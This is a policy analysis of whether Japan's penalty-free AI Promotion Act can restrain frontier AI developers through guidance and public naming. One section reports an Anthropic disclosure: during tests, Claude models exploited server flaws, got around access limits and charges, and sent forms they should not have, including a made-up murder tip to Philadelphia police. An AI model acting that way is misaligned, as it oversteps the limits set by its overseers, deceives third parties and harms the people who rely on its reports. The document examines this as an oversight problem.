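# Whether reputational enforcement can restrain frontier AI developers: the case of Japan

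## What Japan can do to an AI developer that ignores its advice

Japan's AI Promotion Act, a 2025 framework law, commits the national government to promoting artificial intelligence, studying the harm it causes and advising the companies that build or use it. The Act contains no fines and gives no minister the power to order a company to stop. If a developer ignores the government's advice, officials can do little more than tell the public what they have found. Reputational enforcement means trying to change a firm's conduct through advice and the prospect of public exposure, without fines or binding orders.

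Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, are probably the hardest firms to influence in this way. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all headquartered in the United States.

### What the Act requires

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June. The chapters on a national AI plan and a headquarters of cabinet ministers followed on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). Only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles in substance addresses companies, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026) by the law firm One Asia Lawyers.

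Under Article 7, anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in a business, is to make active use of the technology and "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments carry out. This wording comes from the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). The think tank FPF, in *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, describes the duty slightly more weakly, as one to "endeavor to cooperate", but the Act uses that verb for research institutes (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8). The Cabinet Office made this distinction deliberately. In 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), a January 2025 paper explaining the draft bill to the government's legal drafting bureau, it wrote that the bill explicitly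 demands businesses' cooperation because they link research to society.

The stronger verb may make little difference in practice, because the Act does not define cooperation and attaches no consequence to withholding it. The Act also leaves unclear which duty applies to a frontier developer's training work. Such a developer sells products but also runs one of the world's larger research laboratories, and the weaker duty in Article 6 covers institutes that research and develop AI. A company could therefore argue that its training work falls under the weaker duty and only its products under the stronger one.

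Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms. The Cabinet Office mainly had in mind the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. Since those norms do not require governments to impose binding rules, the drafters saw no problem in implementing them through voluntary guidelines. The government adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025, asking firms for internal governance, transparency, adequate safety, business continuity and care over data. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the lawyer Akira Komatsu notes in Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

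Article 16 is the Act's closest thing to an enforcement provision. Under it, the government gathers information on how organisations in Japan and abroad develop and use AI. It also analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use has infringed people's rights, and considers countermeasures. Based on the results, it gives guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses "and other people", or takes "other necessary measures".

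The Cabinet Office expected that last phrase to cover public alerts about cases that might infringe people's rights, new policies to promote AI, and reviews of existing rules. The government can do all of these without a company's consent, and none of them forces the company to do anything. The phrase sets no threshold, amount or procedure for fines or bans, so it would be a mistake to read it as a power to impose them. The government's advisers insisted in February 2025 that rules restricting people's rights have to be clear.

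Komatsu classifies what the government issues under Article 16 as administrative guidance, which is common in Japan. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, such guidance depends on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat anyone unfavourably for declining. A developer that receives a letter asking it to change its chatbot may therefore lawfully refuse.

### Whether the government may name a company

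Public naming is an official statement that identifies a company or service as harmful or uncooperative. Article 16 does not explicitly provide for it. The phrase "make public" occurs only once in the Act, in Article 18, where it refers to the national AI plan.

Yet officials told the press about plans to name businesses while they were drafting the bill. On 20 January 2025 Jiji Press, citing officials, reported the government's plan in *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025). The state would investigate malicious cases that the criminal code and other existing laws could not deal with and advise the business directly. It could then publish the business's name. The plan included no penalties or improvement orders. The officials had in mind AI that might help criminals with cyberattacks or fraud, and AI that might contribute to discrimination.

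The Cabinet Office's paper of the same month already contains Article 16 in essentially its final wording, and its commentary mentions alerts but not company names. Either the plan to name firms was dropped during drafting, or officials thought that "provision of information" already covered it. The Diet exchange closest to the vote does not show which is true. On 27 May, the day before the Act passed, the legislator Toshiko Takeya asked whether the bill would help against child pornography and intimate images made with generative AI. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge, replied that where existing law could not easily deal with a problem and people's rights were at risk, the government would investigate under Article 16 and give guidance, advice and information. His answer, as quoted by the unofficial parliamentary guide 国会まるごとナビ in *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, does not mention publishing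 names.

Lawyers have since read the Act in different ways. Mitsuhiro Gujima, writing for the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025), notes that policy discussions had raised the idea of naming uncooperative businesses, but that "there is no formal mechanism yet for it". Komatsu, by contrast, says the government may, when it deems this necessary, disclose the name of a business that violates its obligations. FPF describes "name and shame" enforcement, but bases this on Japanese news reports rather than the Act's text.

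The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mechanism. Gujima is plainly right that the Act has no procedure. It sets no test for when to publish, and it does not require officials to notify the company or let it reply. But a government does not obviously need a special procedure to tell people that a product is dangerous, and Article 16 allows it to give information to people other than the firm concerned. An alert about a harmful chatbot would be of little use if it did not name the chatbot. The government's advisers also wanted officials to publish safety information about widely used models so that users could recognise and choose the safer providers, which requires naming them.

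So the government can probably name a service that it has investigated and found harmful. It has a weaker legal basis for naming a company simply because the company rejected advice or would not answer questions. Article 16 ties the information to the results of research, and publishing a company's name to punish a refusal is hard to reconcile with the rule against unfavourable treatment of those who decline guidance. A company could at least make this argument, and a cautious ministry would expect it to.

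### Why the government chose a law without penalties

The reasoning is in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report that the government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI legislation completed on 4 February. These advisers had two conflicting worries. The government wanted more AI, but it knew that the public did not trust the technology. Only 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, against 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. In an international survey, just 13% of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and 77% thought that AI needed regulation.

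The advisers accepted that penalties make rules more effective, because a public body can then force compliance. But they warned that regulation may hold back the field it regulates. They also considered it inflexible for a technology that changes quickly, because rules that affect people's rights must be clear, and officials need time to settle exactly what those rules cover. Guidelines are faster and do less harm to innovation, but they depend on companies choosing to follow them.

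The advisers recommended combining the two, with the law regulating only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. They also wrote that Japanese companies are generally so careful to obey the law that a new regulation might make them unnecessarily hesitant about research and services. Politics also favored limited regulation. At the meeting that considered the report, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, called the aim of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country an unshakeable stance, according to Cabinet Office minutes.

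The advisers thought a law without penalties was still worth passing because writing a duty into statute would by itself discipline businesses "at home and abroad" and secure a certain degree of compliance. The whole design depends on this premise, but they gave no example of it working. The remark about careful obedience offers some support for it in the case of Japanese firms, but there is no comparable support in the case of foreign ones. The advisers also conceded in the same report that distance makes it harder to obtain foreign firms' cooperation.

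The advisers recommended a law that clearly covered foreign businesses, with officials working through a Japanese branch or representative where one existed. They pointed out that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and that exempting them would put domestic rivals at a disadvantage. The Act does not state whether it covers foreign companies, but according to Komatsu, the Diet discussions made clear that it should.

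The advisers also relied heavily on existing law. Their report has a table matching AI risks to the statutes that already apply, such as the criminal code for fake sexual images and fraud, copyright law for copied characters, and vehicle and product liability law for a self-driving car that malfunctions. Relying on these statutes is reasonable for many everyday harms, since they carry real consequences. But the table lists "none" under applicable laws for the possibility that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do a wide range of tasks at a human level. This is the area where frontier developers differ most from other companies.

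The Act includes a review clause, which leaves Japan room to change its approach. One Asia Lawyers reports that the national AI plan of July 2026 also promised active and continual review of the rules, including the Act.

### The claim under test

The case for the present Act depends on the claim that advice and publicity alone can change what frontier developers do. That claim covers two different kinds of change and could easily be true of only one.

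A developer can change a product already on sale by adding a filter that blocks certain images, letting rights holders opt out, or posting a notice that tells users what the system does with their data. Such changes are often cheap and quick, and the company may be able to confine them to Japan. Anyone with an account can check whether they work.

A developer can also change how it trains, tests and releases its models. For example, it can change which data it uses, which dangerous abilities it looks for, or how bad a test result has to be before it holds a model back. These decisions usually affect every country where the model is on sale. They can delay the developer by months while competitors carry on, and outsiders see very little of them.

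An example in the Cabinet Office's paper describes a developer that knowingly trains on a pirate site and fails to stop its model from producing close copies of existing works. Stopping the copies is a product change that officials could test themselves, but leaving the site out of the training data is a development change, and they would largely have to take the company's word for it.

Article 16 covers research and development, but it fits products better. Its clause on analysing cases concerns infringements of rights that have already happened, and a model still in the laboratory has not caused any. A catch-all about "other research and studies" gives officials some room to look earlier. But the advisers wanted disclosure about the research stage limited to what was truly necessary, because the systems were not yet in use and the information was often a trade secret. If the government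 persuaded a developer to add a filter to a product, that would therefore be weak evidence that it could get a risky release delayed.

For publicity to move a developer that does not want to move, five things have to go right:

- Detection. The government has to learn what the company has done, even if the company would rather not cooperate with an investigation.
- Willingness to name. Officials have to be ready to identify the company in public, including when ministries use its products or want its investment.
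- Cost to the firm. Customers, investors, staff or foreign regulators have to react in a way that hurts the company, whether in Japan or elsewhere.
- A cost greater than the gain. The damage has to outweigh what the company earns by carrying on, which for a frontier developer includes its place in the race with its rivals.
- A next step after refusal. If the company accepts the bad publicity and still declines, the government needs something harsher to turn to.

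The government does not always need to take all five steps. A company that expects to be named may give way after a private letter, and then the public never hears of the dispute. But it will give way only if it believes the later steps would follow, and the current Act does not include the last one.

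## How the government learns what a developer has done

Japan's government can publicly name a developer only for conduct that officials know about, and the current Act doesn't let them force a company to disclose information. They can test products on sale, collect complaints and ask questions. Beyond that, they rely mostly on what the developer chooses to tell them.

### How an Article 16 investigation works

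Article 16 lets officials collect information on AI development and use in general, without a complaint or any sign of harm. Its clause on individual cases applies only once someone's rights have been infringed. But Minoru Kiuchi told the Diet, as quoted by 国会まるごとナビ, that a risk to people's rights was enough where existing law fell short.

The article gives the task to the state as a whole, but so far the Cabinet Office has published the results. It discusses possible countermeasures with the ministries concerned.

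A company that receives questions may legally withhold any or all of the answers. The Act does not list documents that the company must produce, let officials enter its offices or make a false answer an offence. The company will most likely want to withhold trade secrets, which are common in the development of powerful models.

A hearing in November 2026 gives some idea of how developers handle such material. A Cabinet Office working group, which has been reviewing the Act since October, asked six AI companies about the risks they saw, their safety work and the rules they thought necessary. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report on the group's work, lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them. The Cabinet Office later put four companies' papers online and marked those of OpenAI and the Japanese developer Sakana AI as not public. This was a policy hearing,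 not an Article 16 investigation, and the officials presumably read all six papers, but the public cannot see even what OpenAI submitted about the rules it wants.

Article 16 also sets no deadline or format for publishing results. Officials decide how much to release and whether to identify anyone.

### The investigations so far

In September 2025 the Cabinet Office (内閣府) reported on two surveys under Article 16. It had started both before the AI headquarters, a body of cabinet ministers, existed.

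One survey covered sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. Officials checked about 50 web apps reputed to produce them and found that only a few still could. Cloud companies had suspended the others, or urged them to disable the function, for breaking their terms of use. Apps that people download to their own computers were a harder problem. Officials counted at least 10,000 downloadable image and video generators online and confirmed that some could make sexual deepfakes. These apps take more skill to install, but guides in circulation made them accessible to secondary-school pupils, and a downloaded copy keeps working whatever happens to its publisher.

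The same survey drew on press reports and on a non-profit group that supports victims. The group told officials that the victims were increasingly ordinary people rather than celebrities. It had also recorded more cases in March and April, with misuse of graduation albums the suspected cause. Officials acknowledged that they probably did not know how widely the images had spread, because most circulate in closed online communities.

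The other survey covered AI in hiring and staff appraisal. Officials interviewed several leading makers of such software, who described measures to keep it fair and transparent. Several companies that use the software told officials that people still made the final decisions. Officials reported no major problem, but added that many firms were starting to sell AI interview systems and that some of these firms might not give enough attention to fairness.

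Officials could check far more in the deepfake survey than in the hiring survey. Anyone can open a web app and see what it produces, so the deepfake findings did not depend on the apps' makers. For hiring software, officials mostly had to rely on what they were told by companies willing to talk. A footnote in the hiring results describes another way to get this kind of information. A labour union that wanted an employer to disclose how it used AI in appraisals took the dispute to Tokyo's labour relations commission, which can issue binding orders. The employer settled in 2024, promising suitable disclosure and a human decision on every final appraisal.

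Both surveys ended with officials promising to keep watching and to consider measures with other ministries, and neither named a company. A Cabinet Office (内閣府) planning paper from the same month listed possible subjects for further study: how companies use AI, what AI developers do to make their systems safer, and actual cases of infringed rights. The study of safety measures matters most for frontier developers, but its answers would also be the hardest for officials to check. The government has since also looked into Grok, xAI's chatbot.

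### Companies that did not answer

By autumn 2026, official evidence showed that some companies were not answering. The working group, which first met on 28 October, has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. According to 日本時事新聞, the minutes record a view that the voluntary system for gathering information works in some places and not in others, and a suggestion that it may be time to require certain disclosures by law.

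The group was more specific in its outline of 18 November. It wrote that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, 日本時事新聞 reported the next day. The group did not identify the businesses or the investigations.

Neither document is a formal finding. The minutes leave out the speakers' names, so the remark in October could be one person's opinion. The outline makes the case for new powers, so its drafters had a reason to mention refusals. Still, a Cabinet Office body is admitting to a failure in the Cabinet Office's own system, which is fairly strong evidence that the failure is real. At least one developer, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary, also doubts the voluntary approach and told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" on their own.

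The system relies on naming companies, but the public doesn't know which ones refused to answer the government. Customers therefore can't distinguish a company that ignored the government from one that spent weeks replying, so a firm with nothing to hide has less reason to answer. Refusing may even be safer, because a full answer gives officials facts they would need for a public warning and might not find on their own.

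The outline contains no example of a business facing consequences for refusing, though there are innocent explanations for why it doesn't name the businesses. An outline of a bill is an unusual place to name companies, and officials may still have been talking to them. The legal basis for naming a firm merely because it refused is also weak. The businesses might also have been small app makers rather than frontier developers.

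### The period before release

Members of the working group raised two further gaps, and both concern the time before a model goes on sale.

One member noted that Article 16 assumes an infringement has already happened, and asked whether the government could require a report when an infringement was only feared. This reading is narrower than Kiuchi's. The difference hardly matters in a voluntary system, where officials can ask about anything and the company can decline, but it would become important if reports were compulsory, as the outline proposes.

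The other gap is in the laws for particular industries, on which the Act's designers relied heavily. A member pointed out that these laws apply close to the point of use, and that none of them covers developing a model or experimenting with it. A financial regulator can ask a bank about the AI it uses for lending, but nobody has a comparable role for a model that a developer is still training in its own data centre.

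Both gaps apply to a model still in development, so officials rely entirely on the developer's goodwill to learn about it. Members mentioned that officials also sometimes have no one to ask about an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because nobody knows who developed it.

### What outsiders can see

Officials can see a good deal of what a finished product does. They can send a chatbot the same requests any user could, compare its answers before and after an update, and collect complaints from victims, rights holders and consumer groups. They cannot see the models a company uses only internally, the data it trained them on, the results of its private tests, or how well it protects its models against theft.

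Some conduct leaves traces outside the company and still goes unnoticed. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. ITmedia NEWS's *AnthropicのAI、未解決殺人事件で警察に虚偽の情報提供 米政権は「通知と是正は義務」と警告* (2026) describes four kinds of action: exploiting basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitting forms the models should not have sent, getting around access restrictions or charges on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool.

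In one case the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking part in a test that had it write and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen websites. It reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, made up a sighting of a person near the scene and sent it through the tip form. The sequence of dates shows how little the recipient could learn alone:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 July | The model submits the false tip, which ends up as spam |
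| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the submission |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police |
| 8 October | Anthropic briefs the police, who find the tip in their records |
| 9 October | The police and Anthropic make the case public |

The police had the evidence in their system for more than eleven weeks without knowing what it was. Similarly, a US State Department official told the news site Axios that Anthropic had reported 20 visa application forms submitted through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them.

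Anthropic itself did not know about the tip for 72 days. If a government had asked in August whether the company's models had contacted any police force, Anthropic could honestly have answered "not that we know of". Better powers to demand information would not have helped then, because the company had not yet found the record. To learn of such cases early, a government also needs developers to search their own logs.

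If the form had belonged to a Japanese police force, the case would have fit badly under the main clause of Article 16, because it would be hard to argue that anyone's rights had been infringed. The tip never reached investigators, and the Philadelphia police found no sign of a break-in or data leak. The case was still a useful warning, and Anthropic accepted that similar behaviour could do serious damage as models become more capable.

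Outsiders depend on Anthropic for both the facts of these incidents and their interpretation. According to ITmedia NEWS, the company rated them as far less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier, and said a new system that detects and blocks unintended actions could stop every case it had described. An official in Tokyo with only the published account could not check either claim or tell whether the company had left anything out.

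Anthropic's disclosure also drew criticism. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay unacceptable, and the White House's AI oversight body, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded full disclosure and prompt remedies. A developer that never searched its records, or kept the results to itself, would have avoided this criticism. Governments that base public criticism on voluntary disclosures therefore risk criticising the most forthcoming companies most often.

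### Whether other sources can fill the gap

If a developer does not disclose something, Japanese officials can still learn about it from journalists, foreign regulators or Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), the public body that evaluates the safety of AI models.

Press reporting works well where there are victims, or insiders who will talk to reporters. It contributed to the deepfake survey, for instance. But in the Philadelphia case, the police learned of the tip from Anthropic, and reporters then worked from statements by the company, the police and the White House. The coverage spread the information very quickly, but it depended on the company disclosing that information first.

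Foreign laws should give the Japanese government more information about developers. The working group's papers, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, compare the European Union's AI Act with the laws of California and other US states. The European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ calculations and carry civil penalties of up to $1 million. These laws give the developers they cover a legal reason to keep records and report problems, and Japan can read whatever they publish as a result.

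The Act gives Japan no right to obtain developers' confidential reports from a foreign authority. Thresholds based on computation may also miss some dangerous models. At the October meeting, one member expected models to need less computation in future and wanted tests of ability as well. Google asked the working group to limit any incident reports mainly to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. Under such a rule, Anthropic would not have had to tell Japan about the Philadelphia tip.

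AISI is the most promising of these sources because its results come from its own tests. If it found that a chatbot on sale would help a user plan a cyberattack, the government could warn the public without relying on information from the developer. But the Act does not require developers to give AISI a model before release, or a version without the usual safeguards, so AISI needs the developer's consent to get either. The working group wants the law to expand AISI's role, but its outline does not specify by how much.

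Even with generous access, an evaluation measures only what a model can do under test conditions. It would not have revealed the false tip, and it cannot establish which data a company used for training or whether its security would stop a thief. Toshiharu Furukawa, the digital minister, said in November that Japan would draw on AISI's expertise to deepen risk assessment and information-sharing with other countries. Such sharing could help if a partner institute has better access to a developer than AISI does and its agreement with the developer allows it to pass on what it finds.

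## Whether the government would name firms it relies on

The ministers who would have to warn the public about a harmful leading chatbot are also urging the public to use AI. The prime minister chairs the AI headquarters, and every other minister is a member. The Cabinet Office publishes the results of Article 16 investigations and also coordinates the national plan for AI adoption. In late November 2026, days after a Cabinet Office working group outlined a bill with orders and penalties, another government council discussed how to ease rules that hold back AI, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

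The two aims do not always conflict. Public distrust also holds back adoption, so a warning about one bad service might make people more willing to use the others. The conflict is sharper when the bad service comes from a company that ministries themselves depend on.

### What ministries use

The Digital Agency (デジタル庁), which runs the government's shared computer systems, provides civil servants with a generative AI service called Gennai. The agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) reports that about 100,000 staff could use it by 29 May 2026 and that the agency plans to reach about 180,000. The chat tool then offered Amazon's Nova Lite and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Several of the bodies that already had access might one day have to investigate a developer or warn people about it, including the Cabinet Office, the National Police Agency, the Consumer Affairs Agency, the Personal Information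 Protection Commission and the Fair Trade Commission.

In a survey that 6,439 staff answered in August and September, 71.7% of those who used the service at least weekly were satisfied with it, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). The agency estimated that the service saved each person an average of 1.83 hours a week, based on what staff said about their own work. In October the agency began to let staff build AI agents for multi-step tasks, according to 春夏冬's *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (2026). A supplier becomes harder to replace as staff build more of their procedures around its models.

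OpenAI has a smaller role in Gennai than its announcement implied. On 2 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a "strategic collaboration" with the Digital Agency and described Gennai as "powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology". The Japan Times reported that the agency was also considering developing an app with OpenAI and offering it to other ministries. Yet the agency's lists of chat models for November 2025, March 2026 and May 2026 include no OpenAI models, so ministries have relied on Anthropic and Amazon for everyday chat. xAI appears in none of the lists either, so the government would have less to lose by criticising Grok than Claude.

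The government could probably replace any one of these suppliers. Slides by デジタル庁 (2025) list the models that ministries could already use through the government's shared cloud in October 2025. Amazon's service offered Claude, Google's offered Gemini, Microsoft's offered GPT-4o, and Oracle's offered models from Meta, Cohere and OpenAI. Moving staff from Claude to Gemini would require testing and rebuilding some tools, but it would not leave them without AI. The government depends heavily on American suppliers as a group, but a public warning normally concerns one company, and the government depends much less on any single supplier.

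### Dependence beyond the ministries

The cloud services that host these models are also largely American. For fiscal 2026, the Digital Agency selected four US companies and Sakura Internet, the first Japanese provider to qualify, according to Jiji Press' *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider*. Around late 2023, Amazon served 162 of 175 central and local government projects, Google eight, Oracle three and Microsoft two, according to Asia News Network's *Amazon’s dominance works against domestically made government cloud service in Japan*. The shares may have changed since, but the government did not use Sakura's cloud operationally until a Gennai trial in 2026.

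The wider economy also relies on foreign suppliers. In 2024, Japan paid 6.7 trillion yen more for foreign digital services than it earned from selling its own abroad, according to the economy ministry's *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (2025). Much of that money pays for things other than AI, such as cloud computing, streamed video and online advertising. The ministry warned that relying entirely on foreign AI could widen this digital trade deficit.

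The government nevertheless wants faster adoption. In its second national AI plan, adopted on 14 July 2026, the cabinet called on ministries to lead by example and on all organisations to rethink their work around AI. In its summary of the plan, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) gives no numerical target for adoption but promises benchmarks and yearly revisions. It also cites a Microsoft estimate that 22.5% of people in Japan used generative AI in early 2026, which put the country 48th in the world. A minister who named a major supplier would make the plan's general aim harder to reach, but would not miss an official target by doing so.

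Investment gives ministers another reason to be careful about naming firms. Japan is trying to host an international AI summit as early as possible, partly to attract foreign investment. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the opening of the February 2026 summit in India, and Japan would presumably want them at its own.

### The risk of a dispute with Washington

The US government has linked foreign rules on American technology companies to trade. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and other policies aimed at American firms. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on US chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Neither statement singled out Japan, but Japan is vulnerable to both threats. It spent much of 2025 negotiating lower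 US tariffs on its exports, and its AI developers need American chips.

There is little evidence that this pressure has changed Japan's AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *Japan’s Sovereign Cloud Commitment at the U.S.-Japan Summit* reads Japan's commitment to a "secure and sovereign cloud platform for government data" as a step towards sharing classified information. It points out that the White House fact sheet listed the commitment under defence cooperation, which makes it weak evidence of a challenge to American cloud companies. The Cabinet Office's working group proposed orders and penalties in November 2026, after hearing from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That proposal would be hard to explain if fear of Washington dominated Japanese policy. A stronger test will come if the government submits the bill and American companies object.

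Trade pressure may even make naming a company more attractive than the alternatives. A public warning takes no money from the company and does not close the market to it, so it is harder to present as a trade barrier than a fine. The diplomatic risk also depends on Washington's own view of the company. The White House had itself publicly pressed Anthropic over the false police tip in Philadelphia, so a Japanese warning about the same conduct would have carried little risk. A warning over something only Japan objects to, such as the copying of anime characters, would carry more.

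### Why developers may discount the threat

A company weighing a request from the Japanese government has to consider how much a public warning would hurt it and how likely the government is to issue one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning would cost the company 10 billion yen and the company expects a 2% chance of receiving one. The expected cost of ignoring the request is then 200 million yen, and the company has no financial reason to make a change that costs more than that. Harsher warnings would add little pressure if the company does not expect to receive one.

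One argument is that the government is unlikely to name the companies that matter most, because it depends on them. When Takaichi ordered ministries to make thorough use of Gennai in December 2025, she told them to show the public the value of trustworthy AI by using it. If the government then warned people about Claude, journalists would ask why the police and the Cabinet Office were still entering official information into it. Ministers could avoid the question by staying silent. Developers can see this too, so they may assume that nothing will follow a polite letter.

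Fear of retaliation by a supplier seems a less likely reason for silence. A developer that cut off a government over a safety warning would alarm its other government customers, and Japan could switch to a competitor. Pressure through early access to models is more plausible. A developer can choose which governments get to use a model it is holding back from general release, for example because the model is good at finding security flaws. A government that wants such a model for its cyber defence has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

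As of 5 December 2026, Japan had not formally named any AI developer as harmful or uncooperative under the Act. Ministers have mentioned OpenAI and xAI when describing informal requests to the companies, but those requests are not official findings against them.

This record is consistent with the government being afraid to name its suppliers, but also with the threat working so well that companies always gave way first. The businesses that did not cooperate with Article 16 investigations are a better test, and the government named none of them. This favors dependence over an effective threat as the explanation, but only moderately, because the businesses may have been small app makers that no ministry relies on. If so, the government was reluctant to name even companies it could easily do without, and the cause may be legal caution or habit rather than dependence.

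The government could make firms think a warning is more likely by issuing one. Starting with a company outside Gennai would be easiest and would show that officials are willing to use the power, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would learn less from it about their own chance of being warned. Officials could also limit a warning to one product, which would spare the government much of the embarrassment of warning a supplier. A warning about a consumer image generator, for example, need not imply anything about the text model that the same company supplies to ministries under a separate contract.

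### Conditions in public contracts

A government that buys from AI developers can also set terms for them, and it does not need new powers to do so. The Digital Agency's search for Japanese language models shows how demanding such terms can be. The agency invited applications from December 2025 to January 2026 and described the process in デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026). Applicants had to do the following:

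- supply results from several standard tests, with comparisons to leading foreign models, and explain their work on invented facts, bias and harmful output
- explain how they collected their training data, how they kept pirated material out of it, and how they complied with copyright and privacy law
- agree that the agency could publish part of its evaluation
- provide the model free of charge during fiscal 2026.

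The agency also tested the models itself. It showed each company 50 questions for the first time during an online session, watched the answers appear and collected the results. The questions varied at random between companies, which had to keep them secret. The sample questions include one about the main contents of a 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty", which does not exist, and others about which nationality is the laziest and how to obtain cannabis safely. The agency warned companies that it might turn down any model that fell short.

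Officials obtained information here that they could not have demanded under Article 16, especially about training data. But the agency set these terms, its strictest, only for Japanese applicants, which badly wanted a government customer and had the least bargaining power. Nothing in the published process shows that Anthropic had to explain its training data before Claude went into Gennai.

Foreign companies do accept some conditions. In fiscal 2023 the Digital Agency set 305 technical requirements for government cloud services, which apply to domestic and foreign providers alike, according to its *Government cloud*. The agency also has direct contracts under Japanese law, keeps the data in Japan and controls who can use the encryption keys. It enforces the requirements; Sakura, for example, did not meet them for full use until 27 March 2026, more than two years after the agency first chose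 it. These terms protect the government's data but do not affect how a developer trains its models or when it releases them.

The sums involved also limit what the government can ask of developers. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 gave the whole government AI project 4.4 billion yen. Much of the work went to Japanese contractors, including KDDI for user support and NTT Data for software, so the model developers can have received only part of the money. The official endorsement may be worth more to a frontier developer than the fees. The developer might accept an extra safety test to keep the government as a customer, but it would be unlikely to delay a model's worldwide release.

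The law also forbids punishing a firm for declining administrative guidance, and cancelling a contract because the supplier rejected unrelated advice would look like such punishment. Officials run less legal risk if they write the condition into the tender before anyone bids. Ministries are due to start paying for Gennai out of their own budgets in fiscal 2027, which would be a natural time for the government to ask foreign suppliers the questions it has already asked Japanese ones. Procurement is the strongest reply to the argument from dependence, but present evidence suggests that it mainly helps officials obtain information and secure changes to the products they buy.

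### What developers want from Japan

AI firms also depend on the government. When OpenAI announced its arrangement with the Digital Agency, it said it would pursue certification under ISMAP, the government's security assessment scheme for cloud services. It has also formed a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, with the Japanese technology group SoftBank to sell an AI system to large companies, according to Digital Watch's *Japan and OpenAI team up for public sector AI innovation*. A public quarrel with the government could hurt both projects.

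This gives Japan the most influence over a company that is still trying to become a supplier. OpenAI had announced a partnership but had no model in Gennai's chat tool by May 2026, so it could still lose the chance to be included. Anthropic's Claude was already in the tool, and the company was partly protected from this pressure because ministries use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Japan's influence over a new supplier probably weakens once ministries have built their work around its product.

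SoftBank's role is harder to judge. It could warn OpenAI that ignoring the government would damage their joint business, and its private warning might influence OpenAI more than a letter from a ministry. But SoftBank would also lose money if the government named OpenAI, so it has as much reason to ask ministers not to. There is no public example of a Japanese partner making a frontier developer accept official advice that it had resisted. For now, mutual dependence is a reason to expect politeness and small concessions from developers, but only weak evidence that they would make large ones.

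### Japanese models as substitutes

The government would find it easier to criticise foreign developers if it had a good alternative at home. Political support for one is strong. In May 2026, the governing Liberal Democratic Party's (自由民主党) *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* urged Japan to avoid excessive dependence on particular countries or companies and to keep its bargaining power. The party wants domestic control in areas such as defence, infrastructure and government, but would use the best foreign technology elsewhere.

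In May the Digital Agency signed contracts to try five Japanese models in Gennai: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, SoftBank's Sarashina3 mini, NEC's cotomi v3, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime. The SoftBank group sells OpenAI's products but also competes with OpenAI, because its subsidiary SB Intuitions develops the Sarashina models. Since December 2025, civil servants have been able to translate between Japanese and English in Gennai with a Preferred Networks model, which the company built without basing it on a foreign one. Gennai still offers a separate translation app that runs on Claude and other models and covers more languages.

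The evidence for general work is still incomplete. Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a plan to run tsuzumi 2, Takane and PLaMo on Sakura's cloud and compare them with models already in Gennai from September to November 2026. Staff pick the answer they prefer without knowing which model wrote it. The agency intends to publish a summary this winter and use the results to help decide what to buy next year.

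Even a good result would leave doubts. Staff may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one, and eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) notes that the agency had not published its sample size, mix of tasks or method for measuring errors. The comparison is also weak evidence of how the models would perform as agents, which have to complete long tasks rather than write one good reply. The governing party itself treats equality with the best models as a goal. In its white paper, it asks the economy ministry to develop a Japanese foundation for AI agents that matches the top models by 2027, under a programme with 387.3 billion yen in the fiscal 2026 budget.

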